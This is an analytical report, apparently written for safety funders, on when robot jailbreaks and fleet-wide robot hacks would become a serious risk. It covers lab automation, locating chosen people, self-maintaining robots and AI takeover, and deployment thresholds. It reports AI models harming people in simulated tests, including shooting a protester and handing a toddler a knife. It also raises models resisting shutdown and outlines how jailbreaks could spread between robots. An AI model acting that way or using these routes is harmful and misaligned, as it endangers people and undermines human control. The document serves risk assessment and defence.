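The ability to run a biology laboratory would change the ranking most, because jailbreaking a robot could then lead to the same catastrophe that information-hazard safeguards aim to prevent. Robots that could work in unfamiliar places or find a particular person would make jailbreaks more harmful, but usually to one victim or household at a time. As of early December 2026, general-purpose robots can't do any of this reliably, although AI models have become much better at controlling them since September. Funders haven't agreed how capable robots must be to deserve more attention.

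### Operating unfamiliar hardware

To misuse a machine that has no language model of its own, an attacker has to connect to it, learn its commands and write software for it. A model that could do these steps would let people who know nothing about robotics misuse many more machines.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a test with robot dogs and beach balls. In August 2025, the company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet. Each team first drove its robot with the manufacturer's controller. The team then had to connect its own computers to the robot's camera and laser sensor, write a program to steer the robot, and make it fetch the ball by itself.

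The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, while the team without it finished six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. The team without it believed wrong advice online, gave up on the easiest way to connect and eventually needed a hint. That team was faster at a few later steps. With only one team in each condition, one unusually good or unlucky member could have decided the result. The volunteers also used Claude every day at work, so losing it probably slowed them down more than it would slow most people.

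In a second post titled *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same work to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds on the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. Less than a year earlier, Opus 4.1 had been unable to connect to the robot without human help.

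Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball but couldn't control the push well enough to bring the ball back. A researcher with more robotics experience managed to program the fetch, so the robot was capable of it. The experiment also didn't test low-level control, such as writing the software that coordinates a robot's joints.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026) tested low-level control, mostly in simulation. Models that directly steered a robot arm completed at most 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks. They did far better when they could supervise a smaller model already trained to move the arm, though still worse than the smaller model did alone. Balancing a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the language models could produce fewer than one. A jailbroken language model is therefore most dangerous when it has access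 to another program that already moves the robot well, which many commercial robots include.

Newer models can also write more of the software that connects them to a robot. In a pilot study for *VICTR* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote its own program to send movements to a two-armed robot, including the safety stops. A jailbroken model could presumably write the same program without the stops. In *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), the start-up Dream Labs claims that its model can control two-armed robots it has never seen, from $3 an hour. The claim applies only to robots with simple grippers.

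One way to measure this ability is to time how long a person with no robotics training takes to get an unfamiliar machine to do something new with a model's help. Connecting to a popular robot dog now takes minutes. There seem to be no comparable results for forklifts or other heavy machines. More safety effort on robots would make sense if a model could get most of a varied set of machines working within an hour, including some heavy enough to kill. Much of that effort should go into access controls on the machines, because a company that monitors requests to its coding model would see much the same connection request whether the user wants the robot to fetch a ball or chase a neighbour.

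### Dexterous work in unfamiliar places

A jailbroken robot can do little harm if it fails at most physical tasks. A robot is most useful to an attacker if it can work unsupervised for a long time in a building it wasn't trained in.

Long jobs are hard because errors accumulate. A robot that completes each step 95% of the time finishes a 20-step job only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of 20-step jobs but only 13% of 200-step jobs. It can do better at the same per-step success rate only by noticing and correcting its mistakes.

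In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated 14 robot tasks for the research organisation Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works*. All three navigation tasks, including food delivery, had reached at least pilot use in the real world. Of the 11 tasks that involved handling objects, only warehouse picking had reached that stage, and there the company can design the building around the robot. They identified transferring skills to new objects and places as the main bottleneck. One robot had folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, so robots could already work for a long time if the job hardly varied.

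Robots were also typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. This matters little when a robot is doing laundry, but it gives a potential victim time to get away.

Later tests show rapid but uneven progress. In September, the robot maker Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes that its robots had never entered. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, according to Salvador (2026), *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that Figure gave no credit for partly finished chores and counted any human safety intervention as a failure. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). They had already learned the same three chores in other places, so only the homes and objects were new.

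General-purpose models have improved too. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-6 Astra choose every movement of a simulated robot. Astra beat all 40 specialised robot models on the benchmark's public leaderboard, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 almost always failed. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on real robot arms. It could pick things up and put them down, but it sometimes gripped them unsafely and failed some tasks completely.

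Playground, which runs a leaderboard for robot models, compares the newest ones in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by their odds of outscoring π0, a 2024 model. For two years, the leading model took roughly five months to double its odds, but the doubling time since September has been only about five weeks.

| Test in 2026 | System | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three practised chores in 30 new homes (Salvador) | Figure's Helix 2.5 | 56% |
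| 42 simulated tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra | 22.5% |
| Precision tasks from the same benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | 4% |
| Tasks on real robot arms, without examples (Zhou and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra | 40% |
| Hardest tasks on a real-robot benchmark (Playground) | Best language model | About 10% |

The tests differ too much in difficulty to read the table as a ranking. On the hardest tasks, the best language model needed about 30 minutes and $115 of computing per success. Playground estimates that the best model would complete about nine in ten of these tasks within a year if the pace since September continued, or about a quarter at the slower two-year pace. The faster projection is shaky because much of the recent jump came from two models released eight days apart.

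More capable robots should cause fewer accidents but be more dangerous when jailbroken. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested recent Claude models as controllers of a simulated robot, in scenarios designed to expose failures. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs without being jailbroken. The models nearly always behaved safely in text versions of the scenarios, but when controlling the robot they often failed because they misunderstood their surroundings. A model that recognised the toddler would probably not hand over the knife by mistake, but it would also be better at carrying out a malicious order if someone got past its refusals.

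A good measure of this capability would be the share of varied, hour-long jobs that a robot finishes without help in buildings it has never seen. Existing tests are much shorter. Even the two "long horizon" tasks in one recent set of robot challenges take no more than five minutes, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Once robots can finish half of these hour-long jobs, researchers should test whether jailbroken robots can carry out whole harmful plans, not just single acts. If Playground's faster projection is roughly right, robots could reach that level within a year or two, which is little time to train people in both robotics and model safety. Even then, most of the harm would be bounded, so robot misuse would become the larger problem only if enough robots were in use.

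### Laboratory work

In the largest trial of novices in a real laboratory, only about one in twenty completed the core tasks, with or without help from AI models. An automated laboratory could do much of that work for them. In a "cloud laboratory", customers send instructions over the internet, and machines carry out the experiment with some help from staff. The American company Emerald Cloud Lab has sold this service for years, and Carnegie Mellon University has built a cloud laboratory for academic research.

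The hypothetical attacker from earlier, with a 20% chance at each of five steps, succeeded in about 1 attempt in 3,100. If an automated laboratory raised the chances of success at the skill and production steps to 90% each, the overall chance would rise to about 1 in 150. A chatbot that doubled the attacker's chance of getting the knowledge would raise the overall chance only to about 1 in 1,600. If the laboratory's screening rejected 95% of orders like the attacker's, the chance for an attacker who depended on it would fall back to about 1 in 3,100.

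The two risks merge in an automated laboratory where a language model plans the experiments and operates the equipment, because tricking that model into doing forbidden work is a robot jailbreak with potentially catastrophic results. A laboratory that runs whatever program a customer submits has no model to jailbreak. The attacker would still need the right program, perhaps from a jailbroken chatbot, and the laboratory's main protection would be its checks on customers and orders.

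AI models are starting to gain this kind of access. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic introduced in August to let AI models operate scientific and manufacturing equipment. It works with any company's models, but only a handful of companies could use it at launch. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants AI agents to control lab machines and robots* describes it as one system for many kinds of machine. A shared standard removes much of the work of connecting each instrument separately, which was the part of Project Fetch people found hardest without Claude. It could also give developers one place to add a safety check that covers every instrument.

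General-purpose models are still clumsy at the movements that laboratory work requires. In the simulated tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra never succeeded at inserting tubes into a rack, while the best specialised robot model succeeded 59% of the time. It poured liquid into a cup successfully 4% of the time, compared with 42% for the best specialised model. This is only partly reassuring, because much laboratory automation uses purpose-built machines that move standard containers between fixed positions and don't need human-like hands. Robots also work best in places designed around them, such as automated laboratories.

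Many companies that make synthetic DNA screen customers and check orders for dangerous sequences. Cloud laboratories seem to have no equivalent public standard, and there seems to be no published figure for how many suspicious orders they catch. Experiments are also harder to screen than DNA sequences, because each step may be routine and one laboratory may see only part of a project. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, the Coefficient Giving note, lists the design of suitable controls as an open question.

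Researchers could measure the danger by repeating the novice trial with an automated laboratory and the same kind of harmless stand-in for a virus. They could also send laboratories realistic but harmless test orders and count how many the laboratories question, which is cheap enough to do without waiting for the trial. Neither result seems to exist yet. If a fifth of novices could complete the core tasks with an automated laboratory, instead of about a twentieth, securing these laboratories should rank alongside the best information-hazard safeguards. A lower threshold would be defensible because the potential harm is so large.

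A funder who expects this change could address both robot jailbreaks and dangerous knowledge by supporting research on jailbreaking laboratory controllers. Research on kitchen robots would do much less to prevent an epidemic.

### Finding and attacking a chosen person

A robot that could find a particular person would let an attacker strike from a distance, perhaps without being identified. In a footnote to its robotics note, Coefficient Giving suggests that systems far less capable than a robot army could pose catastrophic risks. Its examples are a system capable of targeted attacks on world leaders and one that can run biology laboratories by itself. It writes that such a system "may already cross that threshold" of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't claim that one exists.

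An engineered pathogen could directly kill huge numbers of people, while killing a leader is a catastrophe only if it leads to something much larger, such as a war. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 helped start the First World War, but the assassination of President Kennedy in 1963 did not lead to a war. A funder who wants to include the risk of assassination would have to multiply the chance of a successful attack by the chance that it sets off a wider disaster.

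Jailbreaking a civilian robot adds most to what an attacker can do when the robot is already somewhere the attacker can't go, such as a hospital ward or a guarded office. In other places, the attacker may be able to steer an ordinary drone by remote control, which doesn't require a language model. Military weapons are a separate problem, because armed forces already use drones to find and kill people, and their operators don't need to jailbreak anything.

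Journalists, trial witnesses and people hiding from violent former partners are more likely victims than world leaders because they usually have no security staff to keep unfamiliar robots away. Their deaths would be terrible, but not catastrophic in the sense that AI companies use the word.

Language models were still bad at navigating in July. Berman and colleagues placed a real Unitree Go2, the robot dog used in earlier jailbreak experiments, facing away from a table marked with a large blue X about 25 feet away. Models could turn the robot until the table came into view and walk it towards the table, but many stopped too far away. One model steered the robot towards the table's reflection in a glass door. Every model failed to complete a single loop of the office hallways. A person is harder to find than a marked table because people move, although newer models may do better. The best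 four-legged robots also run for only about two hours on a battery, according to Rivière and Denain.

Delivery robots navigate much better, using software built for the purpose. An attacker who took over such a robot might need the language model only to choose the destination and recognise the target.

An armed robot can be dangerous even when no one has jailbroken the model controlling it. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) put models in charge of a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun. In one scenario, a protester blocked the entrance to a warehouse. GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs, although its only task was to deliver a package. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. Better models may remove much of this danger, but a model that never shoots unprompted could still shoot after a jailbreak. Keeping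 guns off delivery robots would protect people whether or not the model was jailbroken.

Researchers could safely test whether a robot can find a particular person by asking it to locate a volunteer and touch a tag on their sleeve. Effort should shift toward robot jailbreak research if an unarmed civilian robot could do this in more than half of its attempts, in a building it hadn't seen, after the person who gave the instruction had left. Manufacturers should then restrict searches for named people, and jailbreak researchers should concentrate on getting round those restrictions. Such a result would raise the priority of robot misuse among threats to individuals, but would not put it ahead of engineered pandemics unless many robots could attack at once or an assassination seemed likely to start a war.

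### Robots that maintain themselves

AI systems depend on people to repair machines, supply power and make computer chips. Coefficient Giving's note cites an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that an AI can't take over permanently until it no longer needs this help, because harming the people who maintain it would threaten its survival. Self-maintaining robots would remove that protection.

The risk here is loss of human control, which could do more harm than any attack by a single robot. A suitable measure is how long a group of robots could keep itself, its power supply and its computers running without human labour. The napkin-folding record shows only that a robot can work for a day without help. Some robots can keep moving with a jammed motor or a missing limb, but this doesn't repair the damage. Rivière and Denain rated furniture assembly at the earliest of their five stages and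 found that no robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer. Robots would need similar skills to repair one another, and a whole industry to make their chips.

If robots began to replace each other's worn parts for months without human help, funders should put more money into keeping AI systems under human control. Robot jailbreak research would contribute little to that goal, because a jailbreak test measures whether an outsider can get a model to do something it would otherwise refuse. A model with harmful goals of its own could get a perfect score by refusing every outsider. Training robots to resist suspicious orders might even weaken human control if they learned to ignore a genuine order to stop.

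The two kinds of work overlap in places. Someone could jailbreak a robot into resisting shutdown, and an off switch that the model can't disable protects people whether the danger comes from an attacker or from the model itself.

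## How widely would robots have to be deployed to change the ranking?

If attackers have to jailbreak robots one at a time, robot misuse probably wouldn't rival AI-assisted biological attacks until millions of robots were in use. If one attack could take over a whole fleet, tens of thousands of robots might be enough to cause what legally counts as a catastrophe, though one far smaller than a pandemic. Security researchers have already reached thousands of home robots remotely, but through ordinary software flaws, not jailbreaks.

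### How many robots are there?

Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* put the 2025 total at 16,000, which makes at least 54,000 in under two years.

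Other counts differ a lot. Counterpoint's figure for the first half of 2026 was about 22,000. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists rival estimates of 19,100 worldwide and over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese industry figure of more than 40,000. Some of the gap may come from definitions, such as whether a robot with two arms and wheels counts as a humanoid.

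Most of these machines don't do housework or factory work. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that over 60% of humanoids shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and training-data collection. Another 19% went to customer service and guiding, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. That leaves at most 3%, or fewer than 700 robots, for everything else, including homes, though Counterpoint may have counted some home robots as entertainment. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and other public places.

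Market researchers expect humanoid shipments to rise steeply. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 in 2026, and IDC (2026) expects shipments to pass 510,000 by 2030. Fortune (2026) reported that the research firm Omdia thinks annual shipments of advanced robots could exceed a million by the early 2030s. These firms sell to the industry they describe, so their long-range forecasts may be optimistic.

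Robot dogs are more common. *中国四足机器人，再现无人机的全球统治力* (彭, 2026) cites Counterpoint's figures of 46,000 shipped in 2025 and 35,000 in the first half of 2026, with more than 90,000 expected for all of 2026. The number already in use is less certain. Unitree's prospectus lists 33,294 robot dogs sold from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), but Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* puts the company's total at 115,000. Unitree's sales in early 2026 explain only a small part of the difference.

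Robot vacuum cleaners outnumber all of these. A researcher who watched one region of Amazon's cloud for a day saw more than 1.5 million from one brand, Shark. Robotaxis are much rarer but far heavier. Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 3,000 in late 2025.

The total number of robots overstates the problem, because only robots that act on words, sounds or images through a general-purpose model can be jailbroken. Nobody seems to know what share of the total a language model or robot foundation model controls, and the shipment counts don't separate those robots out. The share is probably small for vacuum cleaners, which mostly use purpose-built navigation software. A robotaxi passenger can choose a destination but can't tell the car how to drive. Many humanoids at shows run rehearsed routines or are steered by a person.

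### When harm grows one robot at a time

Suppose that attackers act separately and each one misuses a single robot. Harm then rises in proportion to the number of robots, as long as the rate of attacks stays the same:

deaths prevented per year = robots × attacks per robot × deaths per attack × share prevented

The earlier worked example assumed one attack a year per 10,000 robots, 0.1 deaths per attack and a programme that prevents 20% of the deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey implied that an information-hazard programme of the same cost could save about 12 lives a year. For the robot programme to match that, there would have to be 6 million robots:

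12 ÷ (1/10,000 × 0.1 × 20%) = 6,000,000

The ranking would change at 600,000 robots if the survey's experts overestimated the risk from AI tenfold, or if robot attacks turn out to be ten times as common as the example assumes. At the forecast pace, the world might have 600,000 humanoids around 2030 and 6 million in the second half of the 2030s, but only some of them would run on models that an attacker could jailbreak.

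The number of attacks per robot may change as robots spread. A violent person needs only one robot, so once most violent people have access to one, further sales add few attacks. But attackers have more reason to spend time on a popular robot, and a phrase that jailbreaks it is likely to be posted online. It would take several years of incident records to tell which effect is stronger.

### When one attack reaches many robots

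If 20,000 robots each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone in a given year, about 20 people get hurt each year, at different times and places, and the manufacturer can learn from the first few cases. If the robots instead all share one flaw, with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of making every robot injure someone on the same day, the average is still 20 injuries a year. But nearly every year would pass without any, and when the flaw did take effect, 20,000 people would get hurt before anyone could learn from earlier cases.

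Robots that share software already make the same mistakes. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its roughly 3,000 robotaxis because cars running their software had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo fixed the fault with a software update, and a malicious update could in principle reach just as many cars.

A single software flaw can affect several robot models. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the official record of a flaw in Unitree's robots, explains that all of the company's robots use software derived from the same code, so the flaw affected two robot dog models and two humanoid models.

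In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published a way to take full control of Unitree's G1 humanoid without a password. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an attacker could then, for example, spy through the cameras or switch off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 40 kilograms. *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026) points out that the attacker has to be close to the first robot. A hacked G1 could also attack other G1s, but only those within Bluetooth range, and Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room.

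An attack of this kind keeps spreading only if each hacked robot reaches, on average, more than one new vulnerable robot. A laboratory's only G1 has no others nearby to reach, but a rental company's depot might hold dozens, and robots that go out to a different event every weekend could carry the attack from one depot to another. Humanoids for hire are already common in China's entertainment business, so spread between depots is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it.

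Flaws in home robots have reached much further because the robots connect to their manufacturer's servers:

| Robot | Machines within reach | What the researcher did | Potential for injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo vacuum | Nearly 7,000 in 24 countries | Found access to cameras, microphones and floor plans | Very low |
| Yarbo yard robot | About 11,000 in over 30 countries | Drove a mower at a reporter from another continent | High, with blades fitted |
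| Shark vacuum | 673,816 answered a test signal | Took control only of vacuums he had bought | Very low |

Sammy Azdoufal, who owned a Romo, found its flaw by accident in February. Fortune (2026) reported that he only wanted to steer his own vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller, and that an AI coding assistant helped him work out how it communicated. The Shark figure counts machines that the researcher saw respond but did not test or take over, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*.

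Yarbo's robot lawnmowers are the most worrying case. Andreas Makris, controlling a mower remotely from Germany, nearly ran over a journalist in the United States, according to OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026). The journalist had agreed to lie in its path. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) reports that access to one machine effectively gave access to the worldwide fleet, and that an attacker could re-arm a mower after someone had pressed the emergency stop. An attacker could therefore have remotely accessed thousands of machines capable of maiming people.

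### Could a jailbreak spread the same way?

These were all software flaws, and nobody jailbroke a model to exploit them. A model that refused every harmful request would not have stopped the attackers, because they bypassed it or the robot had no such model. Better passwords and narrower permissions fix such problems, and jailbreak research contributes almost nothing to fixing them.

A jailbreak has to reach the model as text, sound or images, and an attacker could reach many robots at once by broadcasting it. In 2017, a question in a Burger King television advert set off Google Home speakers in viewers' homes, which began describing a hamburger. This was not a jailbreak, since the speakers were supposed to answer questions, but a harmful instruction in a popular video could reach household robots in the same way. Within hours, Google stopped the speakers from responding to the advert, which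 it could do because they relied on its servers.

An attacker could also put the instruction into text that many robots share. Delivery robots in a hospital may all read the same work orders or notes on a common map, so one malicious note could reach all of them. A jailbroken robot with a loudspeaker could also repeat the jailbreak to the next robot. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a prompt that copied itself from one AI email assistant to another. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment with robots, although BT6's demonstration showed that speech near a Go2 can change its behaviour.

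A jailbreak that spread between robots would probably be less reliable than hacked software. A hacker with full control can send the same motor commands to every machine, but a jailbroken model still chooses each robot's actions, and each robot is in a different room with different objects and people. However, robots that run the same model are likely to have the same weak points. In the 2024 experiments, the simplest fixed phrases worked nearly every time on three quite different systems.

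The two kinds of attack can also be combined. Someone who breaks into a manufacturer's messaging system may be able to send text to every robot but not control the motors. The model's refusals would then be the last defence, which jailbreak research would help strengthen.

### What would a fleet attack do?

AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, had built 20,000 of them by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Imagine a fleet of that size that an attacker can reach remotely. The other inputs are invented:

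20,000 reachable robots × 10% compromised × 5% that carry out the act × 0.5 serious injuries each = 50 injuries

The attacker takes over 2,000 robots, and 100 of them do what the attacker wants. The rest are charging, alone in a room, or unable to complete the movement. The 50 injuries fall one short of the threshold in the California and New York laws, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm would require at least 40 times as many.

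Doubling any of the four inputs doubles the result, so the most important input is the one most likely to be wrong by a large factor. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Plausible range | Resulting injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable robots | 5,000 to 100,000 | 12.5 to 250 |
| Share compromised | 0.1% to 100% | 0.5 to 500 |
| Share that carry out the act | 0.5% to 50% | 5 to 500 |
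| Serious injuries per robot | 0.01 to 1 | 1 to 100 |

The share of robots compromised varies more than any other factor, and the real cases cover most of its range. An attack that needs Bluetooth might reach 20 robots in one warehouse, or 0.1% of a fleet of 20,000. The Yarbo flaws exposed practically every machine. Whether an attacker can reach the robots remotely therefore matters more than whether the manufacturer has sold 20,000 or 100,000. A manufacturer can also reduce the share compromised, for instance by giving every robot its own credentials and sending updates to a few machines first.

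A fleet attack would have to be fairly likely to account for most of the harm from robots. At the earlier rate of one attack a year per 10,000 robots, with about one serious casualty per attack, separate attackers would cause two casualties a year with this fleet. A fleet attack that injured 50 people would have to happen once every 25 years to add as many casualties.

Matching the harm of a pandemic would take a far bigger fleet. If the last two inputs stayed the same, an attacker who compromised every robot would need 4 million of them to injure 100,000 people, and the survey's experts were estimating the chance of an epidemic that *killed* that many. A compromised fleet could plausibly cause a disaster on the scale of a large terrorist attack, but robots would match engineered pathogens only if millions of capable ones shared a weakness.

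### Models that run on the robot

Self-driving cars already plan and steer with onboard computers, and other robot makers want to do the same because connections can fail. The cloud flaws are another reason. Tom's Hardware notes that a series of breaches has increased interest in vacuum cleaners that work fully offline and keep maps and camera images in the home.

Working offline makes a fleet attack harder because attackers can't reach every robot through a central server. It also makes several defences harder. For example, nobody can notice that hundreds of users are trying the same strange phrase if each attempt is recorded only in one robot's own log. The Physical AI Safety Institute also expects on-board models to be easier to hack or to retrain without their safeguards, since the attacker can physically access the hardware.

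Flaws in a manufacturer's cloud are easier to repair than flaws inside the robot. SharkNinja fixed its vacuum cleaners on July 20 by changing permissions in its cloud, so owners didn't have to install anything. Unitree also fixed the cloud part of the G1 flaw from its own servers. The part inside the robot needed new firmware (the software built into the machine), which Modern Robotics & A.I. dates to September 1, and a robot stays vulnerable to that part until its owner installs the firmware. Yarbo's case was worse because the hidden access survived both a factory reset and ordinary updates, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7413* (2026).

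Many robot flaws may never get a fix. A group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON launched a database that includes them on December 2. Of its 255 robot-specific entries, only 127 (about 50%) had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the entries for AI software. The group itself judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect people's physical safety, but this figure is not a count of attacks.

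Anyone can download open-weight models such as Physical Intelligence's π0 and Nvidia's GR00T models. An attacker can practise on a private copy for months without anyone noticing, then use what works on robots from several manufacturers. The developer can't withdraw the copies and may not know which robots contain them, so nobody could send a recall notice to all the owners. Manufacturers usually retrain such a model for their own robots, which may break some attacks, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

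For robots that can hurt someone, a reasonable compromise is to run the model on board but require signed updates, store a log that the owner can hand to investigators, and give the manufacturer a way to order a safe stop. The stop command must be secure, because an attacker could otherwise use it to do harm, for example by halting every delivery robot in a hospital.

### Children, patients and power stations

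The danger depends on where robots are deployed as well as how many there are. A hundred dancing humanoids behind a barrier are less concerning than one that lifts patients out of bed. In the fleet example, moving robots from warehouses to nurseries would raise the last input without changing the first, because small children can't judge when to move away and a 40-kilogram machine can badly injure a toddler just by falling over.

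The market is moving in that direction. UBTECH, another large Chinese maker of humanoids, has launched a brand for companionship, education and entertainment at home. Galbot's robots work in pharmacies, where a jailbroken robot could do serious harm just by handing over the wrong medicine. In such places, safeguards should be independent of the model. For example, a pharmacy can have a separate system compare each package with the prescription, which would also catch accidental errors.

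In critical infrastructure, one robot might be enough to change the ranking. About 40% of the robot dogs shipped in the first half of 2026 went to industrial users, according to Yicai Global's *Industrial-Grade Robodogs Make Up 40% of Global Shipments in First Half* (2026). That is roughly 14,000 machines, and inspection is a typical job for them. A robot that only photographs dials can reveal secrets or get in the way. A robot with an arm and permission to operate switches could cause a blackout, or damage that passes the laws' $1 billion threshold even if it injures fewer than 50 people.

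A robot can be near an important site without being able to control anything there. Makris found 12 Yarbo robots within 3 kilometres of a large nuclear power plant, TechSpot reported, but a robot lawnmower in a nearby garden can't reach the reactor. A more serious example is the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces and security teams use. Spanish researchers found that someone on its local network could steer it and stop its operator from taking back control, and the official advisory lists no fix. Plant operators should find out which controls a robot can physically operate and keep independent safety systems on them.

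### Deployment milestones

The thresholds in the table below are judgements based on the invented inputs above, so better data should change them. Several current values are unknown, and finding them would be cheap and useful.

The first confirmed deliberate injury through a robot jailbreak would be weak evidence of how common such attacks are, however much attention it got. If one occurred in a year among 54,000 robots, the true yearly rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 2 million robots to about 1 in 10,000. The injury should still lead to a thorough investigation and quick repairs to similar robots. Several injuries in one year, or one attack that worked on many robots, would be a much better reason to move large sums to robot jailbreak research.

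| Milestone | Indicator | Present value | Change in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread use | Robots near people that act on words through a general-purpose model | Unknown | At 600,000, make robot jailbreak defence a permanent programme; at 6 million, consider equal funding with information-hazard safeguards |
| Remote reach | Robots able to injure people that one flaw exposes remotely | About 11,000 (Yarbo, 2026) | At 100,000, pay for independent attacks on manufacturers' servers and update systems |
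| Spreading jailbreak | Tests in which one input jailbreaks many robots, or one robot jailbreaks another | None known | After one success on unmodified commercial robots, shift jailbreak research towards whole fleets |
| Vulnerable people | Model-controlled robots in nurseries, hospitals and care homes | Unknown | At 10,000, fund jailbreak tests of complete robots in these settings |
| Critical controls | Sites where a model-controlled robot can operate safety-critical equipment | Unknown | At the first site, test the robot and the independent safety systems together |
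| First deliberate injury | Confirmed injuries through a robot jailbreak | None publicly known | After one, fund an investigation and test every robot that uses the same model; after several in a year, re-estimate the attack rate and the budget |
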